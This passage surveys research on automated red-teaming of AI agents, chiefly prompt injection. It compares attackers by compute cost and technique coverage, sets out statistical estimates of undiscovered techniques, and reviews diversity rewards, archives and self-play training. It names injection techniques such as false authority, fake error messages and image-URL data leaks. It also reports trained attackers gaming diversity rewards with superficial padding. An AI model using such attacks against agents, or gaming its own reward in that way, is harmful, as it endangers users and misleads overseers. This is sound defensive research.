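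ASR also flattens eventually. For the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, increasing attempts per scenario from 41 to 100 raised ASR by only 3.3 percentage points. On IPI Arena, PIMiner broke nothing new after attempt 44.

### What a new technique costs

Attackers can rank differently by cost per attempt than by cost per new technique. In the table below, costs include any training, and the techniques are those that succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo.

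| Attacker | GPU-seconds per attempt | GPU-hours for the run | Techniques | GPU-hours per technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, short sweep | 0.6 | 29 | 26 | 1.1 |
| AUTOPI, full sweep | 0.6 | 96 | 31 | 3.1 |
| AUTOPI, seed-exploiting | 0.6 | 145 | 20 | 7.3 |
| AutoDojo (no workspace) | 2.9 | 51 | 21 | 2.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | at least 4.7 | at least 141 | 21 | at least 6.7 |
| PIMiner | 14.5 | over 220 | 22 | over 10 |

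The three versions of AUTOPI use the same number of tokens per attempt, but the seed-exploiting version uses more than six times as many per technique as the short sweep. PIMiner's attempts use many tokens because its attacker model writes about ten thousand for each one. Token use per attempt also rises during a run, from 2,500 to an average of 11,500.

For Climbing the Hill, the compute per attempt depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes. Damianakis and Psounis estimate its training at 78 GPU-hours, which adds 2.8 GPU-seconds per attempt when spread over 99,000 attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, it would add 28 GPU-seconds to each.

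The GPU-hour figures are rough because they include idle time. The seed-exploiting run used 50% more GPU-hours than the full sweep, although its model servers generated only about three-quarters as many tokens. The figures for GPU-seconds per attempt exclude idle time.

Averages also obscure how steeply the compute needed to find each new technique rises. Extending the short sweep to the full one took another 67 GPU-hours and added five techniques, or about 13 GPU-hours each, compared with 1.1 for each of the first 26. Damianakis and Psounis derived the short sweep's 29 GPU-hours from its share of the full run, so the comparison is based on counts of agent runs. The first 26 techniques took about 3,500 runs each, and the last five took about 43,000 each.

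Some of that increase comes from AUTOPI's rule of stopping at the first success in a scenario. The rule understates coverage, and it also meant that all the later attempts went to the three-quarters of scenarios where the short sweep had failed. A search that continued in the easier scenarios might have found the last five techniques in fewer attempts, or found others, though it would also have used many attempts on repeat successes.

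Software testers know this pattern from fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and watches for crashes. Böhme and Falk report in *Fuzzing* that twice as many machines find the same known bugs in half the time, but that finding a steadily growing number of new bugs in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each additional bug. AUTOPI did better, finding five more techniques with 3.4 times as many runs, or nearly three per doubling. However, two data points can't establish the shape of the curve, and the count can't exceed 34, the number of techniques on the list.

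ASPIRE finds vulnerabilities at a cost of at most $2.00 each, according to He and colleagues. A developer deciding whether to continue needs to know the cost of finding the next vulnerability, which will be higher than the average over the whole run if discoveries are slowing down.

### The chance that the next success is new

A flat discovery curve doesn't show whether the attacker has run out of techniques or has some rare ones left. Ecologists face the same problem when they trap insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, where a "species" might be a particular path through a program's code. In red teaming, a species can be an attack technique.

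The simplest of these methods is the Good-Turing estimate. Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*, published it and gave Alan Turing much of the credit. If *n* successes include *f*₁ techniques that occur exactly once, then

chance that the next success shows a new technique ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

If 200 successes include four techniques seen only once, the estimated chance that the next success uses a new technique is 4/200, or 2%. The developer can expect a new technique after about 50 more successes, which would take about 500 attempts if one in ten succeeds.

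To see why the formula works, set aside each success in turn and ask whether its technique appears among the others. It is missing only if that technique occurs once in the whole record, so *f*₁ of the *n* successes would have been new. The expected value of *f*₁/*n* is

Σ *p*ₖ (1 − *p*ₖ)^(*n* − 1),

where *p*ₖ is the share of the attacker's successes that use technique *k*. This is exactly the chance that the *n*th success shows a technique that the first *n* − 1 didn't.

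If attacks combine techniques, 4/200 becomes the expected number of new techniques in the next successful attack. This is at least as large as the chance that the attack includes any new technique. Böhme also gives a version that divides by the total number of labels. With five labels per attack, the chance that the next label is new is 4/1,000.

The estimate is much steadier than the time since the last discovery, which testers usually rely on. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library. After 12 hours, it had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had been seen only once, so the expected wait for a new path was about 142,000 more inputs, or a minute and a half. After 24 hours, the expected wait had grown to 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes. An estimate based on the time since the last discovery could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds.

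A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many techniques the attacker would find in unlimited time. It adds to the number already found roughly

*f*₁² / (2 *f*₂),

where *f*₂ is the number of techniques seen exactly twice. If the 200 successes cover 15 techniques, with four seen once and two seen twice, the formula adds four, for a total of 19. Böhme's extrapolation formula then predicts that another 200 successes would turn up two or three of those four.

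Chao1 gives a minimum. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies this kind of estimate to language models, also notes that it errs low. No record can rule out a large number of things too rare to have appeared in it. Efron and Thisted (1976) had the same problem when estimating Shakespeare's vocabulary. From the 31,534 different words in his works, they inferred that he knew at least about 35,000 more, but they could not set an upper limit.

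### Checking the estimate repeatedly

A developer will probably want to recalculate the estimate as testing continues and stop once it is low enough. But the estimate fluctuates, so a developer who stops the first time it falls below 2% will tend to stop when it is too low by chance.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. The developer can define a new failure as one that existing fixes wouldn't address, and this definition suits attacks well.

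Their method resembles a bet. Suppose the chance that a test reveals a new failure is still at least 2%. A bettor starts with $1, gains 2% after every test that shows nothing new and loses 98% after every test that does. The bettor can't profit on average, and so has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the money does reach $20, which takes 152 tests if none reveals a new failure, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below 2%. This conclusion holds whenever the money reaches $20, because the chance of a new failure can only fall as the list of known failures grows. In the full method, Li and colleagues combine bets of many sizes and starting times, so that the bettor can recover from a burst of early discoveries.

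The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent draws from the tasks the system will meet after release. Li and colleagues can also correct for a known difference between the tests and those tasks. But nobody knows what mix of attack techniques outsiders will use, and no correction can account for a technique that the tester's attacker never produces.

### Why a collapsed attacker looks finished

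All these estimates describe a single attacker, which is a weakness for red teaming. Böhme states that his estimates hold only within the fuzzer's own search space, and he compares this to trapping. A net misses anything smaller than its mesh, and a light trap misses species that light doesn't attract.

If an attacker has succeeded 1,000 times, always with a false claim of authority, no technique occurs exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that its next success uses a new technique is 0/1,000. That is about right as a forecast for this attacker, but it doesn't show whether a fake error message would work.

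Collapse can even make the estimate look better. Suppose an attacker can succeed with 20 techniques and uses them equally often. After 40 successes, it will have used about 17 of them on average, and the expected estimate is 13.5%. Training then concentrates 95% of its successes on one technique and spreads the rest evenly across the other 19. In another 40 successes, the attacker will use about three techniques on average, but the expected estimate from those successes falls to 4.5%. A developer who used the estimate to decide when to stop testing would stop sooner after the collapse, even though the attacker had used fewer techniques.

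In AUTOPI, the seed-exploiting version found nothing new in its last 501 attempts per scenario, so its later successes would have suggested that almost nothing was left to find. But the full sweep, on the same scenarios with the same target and attacker model, succeeded with 12 techniques that the seed-exploiting version never succeeded with.

The estimates also assume that an attacker's behavior stays fixed, but many attackers learn as they go. Böhme found that when fuzzers build on their own discoveries, the number of discoveries can appear to level off and then jump, for instance when a fuzzer finds a value that a file format requires. In one run, the number of known paths rose suddenly from about 2,000 to 2,500 after about 65 hours. A search loop that finds a new strategy could produce a similar jump.

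A sweep also violates the assumption, because it tries techniques in the order they are listed. The Good-Turing estimate therefore suits repeated sampling, on the same mix of scenarios, from a prompted attacker or a trained one whose weights no longer change.

### Estimating from two attackers

A second attacker gives some information about what the first one can't reach. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same calculation can estimate the total number of attack techniques from the share of the second attacker's techniques that the first also found.

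On AgentDojo, AUTOPI's full sweep succeeded with 31 techniques, and its three rivals together succeeded with 28. Both lists contain 25 of these. The sweep therefore found 25 of the rivals' 28 techniques, or 89%. If it found the same share of all working techniques, the total is

31 × 28 / 25 ≈ 34.7.

Together, the two lists contain all 34 PIAtlas techniques (31 + 28 − 25 = 34). Their overlap of 25 means little, because any two lists of these sizes drawn from 34 techniques must share at least 25.

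The calculation requires that a technique's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. This is unlikely here because the attackers faced the same target, so a technique that works easily against Qwen should turn up on both lists. Suppose there were 60 working techniques, 30 easy ones that each side finds 90% of the time and 30 hard ones that each side finds 10% of the time. Each list would have about 30 techniques, with 24.6 in common on average, and the formula would give 36.6 instead of 60.

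Three of the four attackers used the same Qwen model to write attacks, and any mistakes by the labelling model could appear on both lists. Both factors could increase the overlap and lower the estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because AUTOPI prompts for techniques that the other attackers have no reason to try, which reduces the overlap.

The taxonomy would limit the answer even if the lists were independent. Every label must be one of the 34, so the combined list can't grow past 34, however many unlisted ways of building an attack exist. At most, the data can show that the four attackers have together used every label on this list against this target.

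### A different attacker or more attempts

A developer who had already run the seed-exploiting search would have found more new techniques by switching to a different search than by continuing. The seed-exploiting search added no techniques after its 100th attempt. The short sweep used 29 GPU-hours and would have added at least six, since it covers 26 techniques and the seed-exploiting search covers 20. A low Good-Turing estimate is a good reason to stop running an attacker, but it doesn't justify ending the testing, because a different attacker may still find new techniques.

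The advantage depends on which attacker runs first. After the full sweep, the seed-exploiting version would have added one technique for 145 GPU-hours. The three rivals together would have added three techniques for more than 410 GPU-hours, or at least 137 per technique. That is ten times what the sweep needed for each of its last five techniques, although one rival alone might have found all three with fewer GPU-hours. More sweeping might also have found them, but 529 attempts per scenario had not.

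A second attacker is most useful if it chooses its techniques differently. The full sweep complements the seed-exploiting version because it follows a list instead of rewriting attacks that already work. Changing the attacker model may help less if the new model still repeats whatever scores well. When He et al. tested ASPIRE with four attacker models, the spread of its injection methods hardly changed.

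Against a very robust target, a developer may have to run more attempts first. The full sweep ran Claude Haiku 5.5 about 44,500 times and broke six scenarios, or roughly one per 7,400 runs. With only six successes, each technique seen just once moves the Good-Turing estimate by 17 percentage points, so the estimate is too coarse to show whether the attacker has anything left to find.

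## Rewards, archives and taxonomies that promote diversity

Besides switching to a different attacker, researchers have tried to find more techniques by making a single attacker's attacks more varied. Some add a diversity reward to its training. Others store the best attack of each kind in an archive, or work through a list of risks, tools or techniques. All these approaches depend on a rule for what counts as a different attack, and an attacker can often satisfy the rule without using a new technique.

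### Rewarding distance from earlier attacks

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added a bonus to the attacker's reward for attacks that differed in phrasing and embedding from its earlier ones. The attacker therefore earned less for repeating a successful attack than for finding an equally successful new one. It also chose which harm to pursue, and Song and colleagues point out that diversity scores for such attackers mix changes of topic with changes of method.

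Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker a goal and had it write ten attacks in a row, rewarding it for making each one unlike those before it. On indirect prompt injection, this raised diversity to nearly the level of one-shot prompting, which involves no training. The reward therefore seems to have preserved variety more than it increased it. The ranking also depended on the measure. An attacker trained to vary its style was more diverse when they measured style alone, but another version was more diverse when they compared whole attacks.

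### Superficial changes that earn the reward

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) show in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* how easily an attacker can exploit this kind of reward. They used GRPO to train RL-Hammer, an attacker built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It wrote injections for InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. They removed the KL penalty because it was limiting the attacker's success, but this left nothing to counteract the pressure towards a single best style. The attacker often converged on one universal pattern. In one run, it added the same sentences before and after every request, so a fixed template could have replaced the model.

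They then added diversity rewards based on different measures of similarity. In the table, lower similarity means more variety. The judge is GPT-4o-mini.

| Diversity reward | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to the judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
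| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Each reward greatly lowered the measure it was based on, with almost no drop in attack success. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy throughout. The attacker with the BLEU reward had learned to vary its wording and capitalisation, but its attacks were slightly more similar by embedding than those of the attacker with no diversity reward. The attacker with the embedding reward put an irrelevant question in front of each injection, which changed the embedding but not the part that made the attack succeed.

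Asking a language model to judge similarity may not solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini rated the similarity of the attacks trained on embeddings at only 0.01, even though they shared a strategy.

These results make sense if the attacker varies its prompts in whichever way lowers its success rate least. Suppose a new technique would lower the rate from 60% to 50%, while adding an irrelevant question would lower it only to 59%. If both earned the same diversity reward, training would favour adding the question. The success rates in the table match those for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weak target that obeyed the unaltered instruction 31% of the time, so padding probably lowered the attacker's success rate very little here. Padding might lower it more against a robust target, but so might a change of technique.

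### A reward that sometimes stopped training

Padmakumar and colleagues had the model write a fixed set of reference attacks before training. During training, each new attack earned one reward for success and another for having an embedding far from those of the reference attacks.

In one configuration, with Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, the added term slightly lowered success on goals included in training but raised it on other goals. Successful attacks also became more diverse, even compared with the untrained model's. But adding the term to the best configuration, which used Google's Gemma-3-12b as target and judge, made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded. The researchers couldn't explain the collapse and lacked the compute to try other weights. Every result comes from a single run, so the improvement in the Qwen configuration could be partly luck.

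The balance between the two rewards may have contributed. The appendix lists the reward for success as 0.2 in both configurations, although the main text gives 1.0 for the best one. If it was 0.2, a failed attack could receive a higher reward than a successful one by being different enough from the references. That can't be the whole explanation, since the appendix lists the same values for the configuration that improved.

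A fixed reference set also doesn't penalise repetition. An attacker could earn full credit every time by repeating one text that is far from all the references. This may be why Padmakumar and colleagues couldn't identify any new features when they read samples from the attacker trained with the diversity term.

### CoFiBreak's two levels of reward

In CoFiBreak, Song and colleagues give a diversity reward only to attacks that are already reasonably effective. A judge grades the target's reply on how well it matches the harmful goal, how far it complies and how detailed it is. The grades combine into a score from 0 to 1, and an attack must score above 0.45 to earn the diversity reward.

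For attacks that qualify, the "coarse" reward favours strategies that are rare among the other attacks on the same goal. A judge reads each turn of the conversation and labels it with any of seven strategies, including gradual escalation, role-play and obfuscation. It has to quote words from the turn to support each label, and the program discards labels whose quotations don't appear there. If *p*ₖ is strategy *k*'s share of an attack's labels, and *m*ₖ is its average share among the qualifying attacks in the group, the reward is

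*R* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *m*ₖ + α Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, with α = 0.3.

The first part is large when an attack uses strategies that are rare in the group. The second part is zero for an attack that uses one strategy and negative for an attack that mixes several.

Suppose the group's average mix is 80% role-play, 10% obfuscation and 10% logical tricks. An attack that uses only role-play gets 0.22, one that uses only obfuscation gets 2.30, and one with four turns of role-play and one of obfuscation gets 0.49. The attacker can earn more by adding a rarely used strategy to one turn, without giving up the strategy that works. This may also create a loophole, because the turn of obfuscation earns credit even if the attack would have succeeded without it.

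The "fine" reward is meant to stop the attacker from reusing the same persona, framing or output format within a strategy. It measures the distance between attack embeddings after LEACE has erased information about the goal from them. One part of the reward compares an attack with its nearest neighbour in the group, and the other compares it with the 16 most similar attacks from recent training steps. The second comparison discourages the attacker from settling on a single new text, which a fixed reference set would allow.

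### How much variety CoFiBreak added

The strongest baseline was SEMA, a multi-turn attacker trained only for success. CoFiBreak shares SEMA's success reward, base model and training goals, so the diversity rewards are probably the main difference between them. Song and colleagues compared the two on HarmBench, another public list of harmful requests, using their separate list of 397 strategies. At equal numbers of successful attacks, CoFiBreak covered 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

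CoFiBreak combined slightly more strategies in each conversation than SEMA (3.07 against 2.67), but that accounts for only a small part of the difference. A bigger concern is that some strategies on the list describe what the attacker asks for, such as suppliers of illegal goods, more than how it gets the target to comply. Part of the gain may therefore come from variety in the requests.

The added variety didn't generally reduce success. CoFiBreak trained only against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its ASR@10 on AdvBench was 71.0% against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24.4% for SEMA. Against GPT-5-mini, SEMA did better on AdvBench (26.9% to 20.0%) and worse on HarmBench (23.3% to 35.2%). The targets also had different weaknesses, so an attacker with more strategies is more likely to have one that works on a new target. Successful attacks on GPT-5-mini most often used a fictional context, while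 those on Claude Opus 4.6 most often drew out instructions step by step.

Requiring attacks to be effective first seems to matter a great deal. In a smaller test on 30 goals, removing this requirement raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered success per attempt from 66.7% to 41.3%. Removing the coarse reward lowered diversity to 0.24 and success to 57.3%, and removing the fine reward lowered diversity to 0.18 and success to 60.0%. Each version made only 150 attempts, so sampling error alone is around four percentage points for each success rate.

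Some repetition remains. Several of the successful attacks that Song and colleagues print have quite different goals but follow a similar five-turn pattern. They open with a writing project, build up the content in pieces and ask for it all to be combined at the end. A handful of selected examples can't show how common this pattern is, but it would be worth checking, because a defence that recognised it might stop all the attacks that follow it, whatever strategies the judge had found in individual turns.

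A training run costs about $24 in fees for the judge and embedding models, plus the use of four Nvidia B200 GPUs. After training, the attacker runs without the judge or the embeddings and writes an attack in 0.05 seconds. Diversity in the smaller test fell to 0.23 when the list had 20 strategies instead of seven. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list can't take in new strategies as they emerge. They tested CoFiBreak only on chat, where the attacker can spread an attack over several turns, while an injection planted in an email usually has to work in one.

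### Keeping the best attack in every cell

In the reward schemes, every style still competes with the others in the same group. An archive removes most of that competition by giving each kind of attack its own place. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, arranged attacks on chat models in a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. Each cell holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The search repeats five steps:

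1. Choose an attack already in the grid as the parent.
2. Choose a cell to fill or improve, with a preference for cells whose current attack is weak.
3. Have a language model rewrite the parent to suit the chosen cell's harm and style.
4. Discard the rewrite if it is too similar to the parent.
5. Run the new attack on the target, and keep it if it does better than the one already in the cell.

The following small grid adapts the method to agents, with invented success rates. An arrow shows a change during the search.

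| | False authority | Fake error message | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | 60% | empty → 15% | 10% → 25% |
| Move money | 20% | empty | empty |

The search first takes the attack that succeeds 60% of the time as a parent and rewrites it as a fake error message. The new attack succeeds only 15% of the time, but the search keeps it because its cell was empty. The next rewrite turns the same parent into an appeal to urgency and succeeds 25% of the time, so it replaces the 10% attack in its cell. A third rewrite, which uses false authority to move money, succeeds 10% of the time, so the search discards it and keeps the existing 20% attack.

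A search that kept only its best three attacks would have dropped the fake error message, because three others succeed more often. The archive keeps it and can later use it as a parent for new attacks. This example compares attacks by success rate, while *Rainbow Teaming* has a judge model compare the target's replies, but the competition within each cell works the same way.

### What a full grid can hide

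A rewritten attack may lack the property its archive cell requires. AUTOPI's sweep had the same problem when its attacker model didn't use the requested sub-technique. If an archive files attacks by the requested label, its fake-error column could fill with attacks that make false claims of authority instead. Checking each attack with a separate labelling model would reduce these errors, but it would require extra model calls, and the labeller would make mistakes of its own.

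A subtler problem is that every new attack is a rewrite of an older one, so it may keep whatever made the parent work. For example, the fake error message may still end with an administrator's order. If that order is what persuades the agent, the attack belongs in its column but exploits the same weakness as its parent. After a few generations, the order could be in every cell. The developer would see a full grid, even though one defence against false authority might stop most of the attacks in it.

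Grids also grow quickly. Crossing the 34 techniques in PIAtlas with the 43 consequences that ASPIRE found would give 1,462 cells, and ten attempts in each would take 14,620 episodes. Adding a third dimension with five channels would multiply both numbers by five. Many combinations would make no sense for a particular agent. A cell can also be empty because the target resists that combination or because the search included few attempts at it.

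*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) combines this approach with reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues describe the method as training separate attackers for different strategies. An attacker that specialises in a weaker strategy isn't penalised when another strategy works better. That penalty caused the narrowing in GRPO. But an attacker whose strategy almost never works at first would have too few successes to learn from. Training several attackers also takes more compute than training one.

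*T-MAP* (2026) adapts evolutionary search to agents by using the record of their tool calls to guide new attacks. An agent can agree to a harmful request and then fail to carry it out, for example by calling the wrong tool. Judging the reply alone would count that as a success. The record shows where the attempt stopped, so the next rewrite can address that step. Attacks can also be distinguished by their route through the agent's tools, which isn't visible in the attack text.

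### Working through a list

A generator can take its variety from a list that a person or another program has already written, instead of having to discover it. AUTOPI's sweep uses a list of techniques. *SIRAJ* (2025) starts from the definition of an agent and generates test cases that cover different harmful outcomes, sequences of tool calls and sources of risk. It then refines the attacks using records of earlier attempts. Deriving the list from the agent's own tools avoids tests for actions the agent can't take, but the tests differ mainly in what goes wrong and by what route, so they could all persuade the agent in the same way.

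A model can write the list. For their attacker's prompts, Padmakumar and colleagues had a larger model write 100 examples of each goal and 20 ways of disguising it. People supplied only the goal, in ordinary language, and the instructions for generating the rest. But a model asked for disguises will mostly suggest ones it has seen described, so the list is likely to cover best the attacks that defenders already know about.

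Generated lists can also drift from what the developer meant to test. One goal was to make a model leak data through the URL of an embedded image, but many of the generated prompts didn't specify an image. The attacker then wrote attacks for a related goal, and the detector, which checked for an image, recorded no successes. A developer could easily mistake this result for evidence that the target is robust.

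### Finding an attack that nobody listed

| Remedy | What people specify in advance | When an unlisted technique earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Text-distance reward | A measure of similarity | If the text is unlike earlier attacks |
| CoFiBreak | Seven strategies and an embedding model | If the text is unlike others, or the judge gives it a rare label |
| Archive | The sides of the grid and their categories | If it beats the current attack in an existing cell |
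| Generation from a list | Risks, tools or techniques, or a way to generate them | If it appears while the model is writing a listed item |

A text-distance reward requires the least human work and, in principle, doesn't limit what the attacker can find. But it rewards an irrelevant question as much as a new technique, and the irrelevant question is usually easier to find. A list of techniques makes the attacker much more likely to try known techniques that are weak against agents, such as encoding or fiction. It gives the attacker no particular reason to look beyond the list. If the attacker does find an unlisted technique, the program may give it the nearest existing label, so the developer won't learn that it is new.

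Results published only as pass marks don't help outsiders judge how diverse the attacks were. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the model card for Google's newest model, which lists human and automated red teaming and states that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds". A target could meet a threshold for success rates after facing 30 techniques or only one. thezvi complains more broadly that the accompanying 217-page safety report often gives scores without enough information to tell what they mean.

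Training the attacker several times with different random seeds is a simple alternative that requires no list and no measure of similarity. Wen and colleagues found that different seeds led RL-Hammer to different strategies. One attacker became polite and deferential, while another gave forceful commands. If each run settled on one of five equally likely strategies, five runs would find an average of 3.4 different strategies. The real odds are probably less even, which would lower the average. In Tava's experiments, hypothetical framing was the most common or nearly the most common strategy at the end of both the first run and the third. More seeds also can't help with a technique that the starting model never tries.

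A developer who uses a list of attack strategies can look for gaps by reading the attacks that don't fit it. CoFiBreak's judge can leave a conversation unlabelled, and did so for at most 1.17% of conversations in the main training run. With 28 attacks on each of 416 goals, repeated three times, that is no more than about 400 of 35,000 conversations, which one person could read in a few days. Most would probably be plain requests or failed attempts, but any successful attack among them would be a good candidate for an eighth strategy.

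## Training an attacker against changing or multiple defenders

Besides using diversity rewards, archives or lists to change how an attacker searches, a developer can change the target it attacks. How well a technique works depends on the target. Training against a target that learns, or against a mix of different targets, can therefore change which technique earns the most reward, without anyone having to define what counts as a different attack.

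### Payoffs against three defenders

Suppose three techniques have these success rates against three defenders:

| | Defender A | Defender B | Defender C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 60% | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| Fake error message | 20% | 50% | 10% | 27% |
| Urgency | 10% | 20% | 40% | 23% |

An attacker trained only against a fixed Defender A does best by always claiming false authority. If A trains on those attacks, their success rate falls. Once it drops below 20%, the attacker has a reason to switch to the fake error message, which then works better. At 30%, false authority would still be the best choice. A learning defender therefore has to learn enough to make the leading technique less successful than an alternative.

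Even then, the attacker may use only one technique at a time. It might go through several during training, but a developer who kept only the final attacker would get only the last one. If A forgot its earlier training, the attacker could also go back to false authority.

Training against several defenders can reward several techniques at once. An attacker that uses the best technique against each of A, B and C succeeds 50% of the time and uses all three techniques, but it has to find out which defender it is facing. If it can't, its best choice is to always use false authority, which succeeds 33% of the time.

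Rewarding each attack for its combined results on several targets also favours a technique that works fairly well on all of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues trained their attacker, RL-Hammer, with rewards from multiple targets because successes were rare. These rewards may be one reason RL-Hammer often converged on a universal pattern.

Adding defenders doesn't increase attack diversity if one technique works best against all of them. For example, a fourth technique that succeeded 70% of the time against A, B and C would displace the other three.

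### Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a learning defender in chat. Its system, Self-RedTeam, uses self-play, in which one language model acts as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless seed prompt, and as the defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. The attacker is rewarded when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender is rewarded for avoiding both, so it can't win by refusing everything. Each role reasons before writing, and the other never sees that reasoning.

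Liu and colleagues motivate this design with a result from game theory. A defender that always refuses scores zero, so at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the defender must score at least zero on average. If any prompt still drew a harmful answer, which scores below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. But they assume that the attacker can switch to any prompt that works. A real attacker that has collapsed onto one tactic may never find such a prompt, and training can then stabilise while the defender is still vulnerable.

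Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained through self-play with one trained against a fixed defender to see whether self-play kept the attacks varied. Late in training, they sampled about 250 attacks from each attacker, using the same seed prompts. GPT-4o compared each attack with its seed and chose the dominant tactic from a published list of 35.

| | Attacker trained alone | Self-play attacker |
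|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy, in bits | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Effective number, harmless seeds only | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The attacker that was trained alone embedded the request in a detailed narrative in 214 of 248 attacks (86.3%). The self-play attacker divided its attacks mainly among softened wording (29.8%), detailed narrative (27.6%), implied harm (24.4%), moral justification (10.7%) and coded language (6.7%). The difference is far too large to be sampling error, though it is smaller on harmless seeds.

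### What the tactic labels leave open

Self-play spread the attacks more evenly across tactics but doesn't seem to have used more of the listed tactics. Its five main tactics account for 99.2% of its attacks, which leaves about two attacks, so it used at most seven tactics. The published shares and entropy for the attacker trained alone imply that it used at least seven, most of them only a few times.

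The labels also include failed attacks. The self-play attacker succeeded less often as its defender improved, so some of its variety may come from attacks that didn't work. Liu and colleagues don't report successes by tactic, so it is unknown how many tactics worked for each attacker.

GPT-4o may also have counted some single tactics as two. Softened wording and implied harm both make a request sound less harmful, so a model could easily label the same tactic one way in some attacks and the other way in others. Merging the two labels would lower the self-play attacker's effective number of tactics from 4.6 to about 3.2, still well above 1.9. Allowing only one label per attack also hides attacks that combine tactics, and Liu and colleagues don't report having people check the labels.

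They also cite perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, as evidence that the self-play attacks are new. Measured with the untrained model, it rose from 8.62 to 24.74. However, the main text reports 8.62 for the attacker trained alone, while an appendix reports it for the untrained model. An old tactic phrased oddly can also have high perplexity.

The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by embedding distance than those of the attacker trained alone, but only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model's. So self-play seems mostly to have preserved variety that the attacker trained alone lost.

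Self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks, even though its defender was learning too. Liu and colleagues' explanation for the variety, that the attacker and defender adapt to each other, is therefore incomplete.

Other experiments with a learning defender were less successful at keeping attacks diverse. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that diversity tended to collapse when they trained an attacker and defender together, and Tava found that defender updates only delayed the loss of diversity. Bullwinkel and colleagues began joint training with an attacker that had already trained alone, so its attacks may have lacked diversity from the start. Tava's defender may have learned too little. Late in training, 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against its latest version, so the attacker was still rewarded for repeating its leading attack. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast,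 both roles started from the same model and the defender gradually outperformed the attacker. Any of these differences could have affected diversity, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, at a much larger scale and against a population of defenders. As Wallace and colleagues describe it, each round has seven steps:

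1. The training program picks a task, a set of starting files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data. The attacker usually also sees the user's latest message.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one. The program discards the practice runs.
4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. Invalid attacks earn nothing.
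5. The program inserts the submitted attack, and the defender continues from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In practice runs, GPT-Red can often see the defender's actions, the defender's token probabilities, and feedback from judge models. It can also write code that tests many variants of an attack. This lets GPT-Red learn which techniques work against the defender it is facing. The attacker in the payoff table needs the same information before it can gain from using all three techniques.

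Wallace and colleagues built most of the environments by converting tasks that OpenAI used to train its models' general abilities. The defender might be browsing the web, reading email or a calendar, calling a developer's functions or writing code. In some environments, the attacker has to put its instructions in an image. Others involve chat messages that conflict with the developer's instructions, or requests that the defender should refuse. GPT-Red therefore trains on many channels and consequences, but a single technique could still succeed in most of the environments.

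GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues don't say how many defenders were in this final run or how many of them kept learning during it.

### One learning defender

Before the final run, Wallace and colleagues studied self-play in smaller experiments, with one of the smaller GPT-5 models as the defender. The attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker started with simple attempts to override earlier instructions and only later produced text that imitated the defender's own reasoning.

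Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker hadn't lost its ability to beat earlier defenders. This is evidence that the attacker grew stronger, but it doesn't show that its attacks were varied at any one time, because a single attack that worked on every version of the defender would produce the same result.

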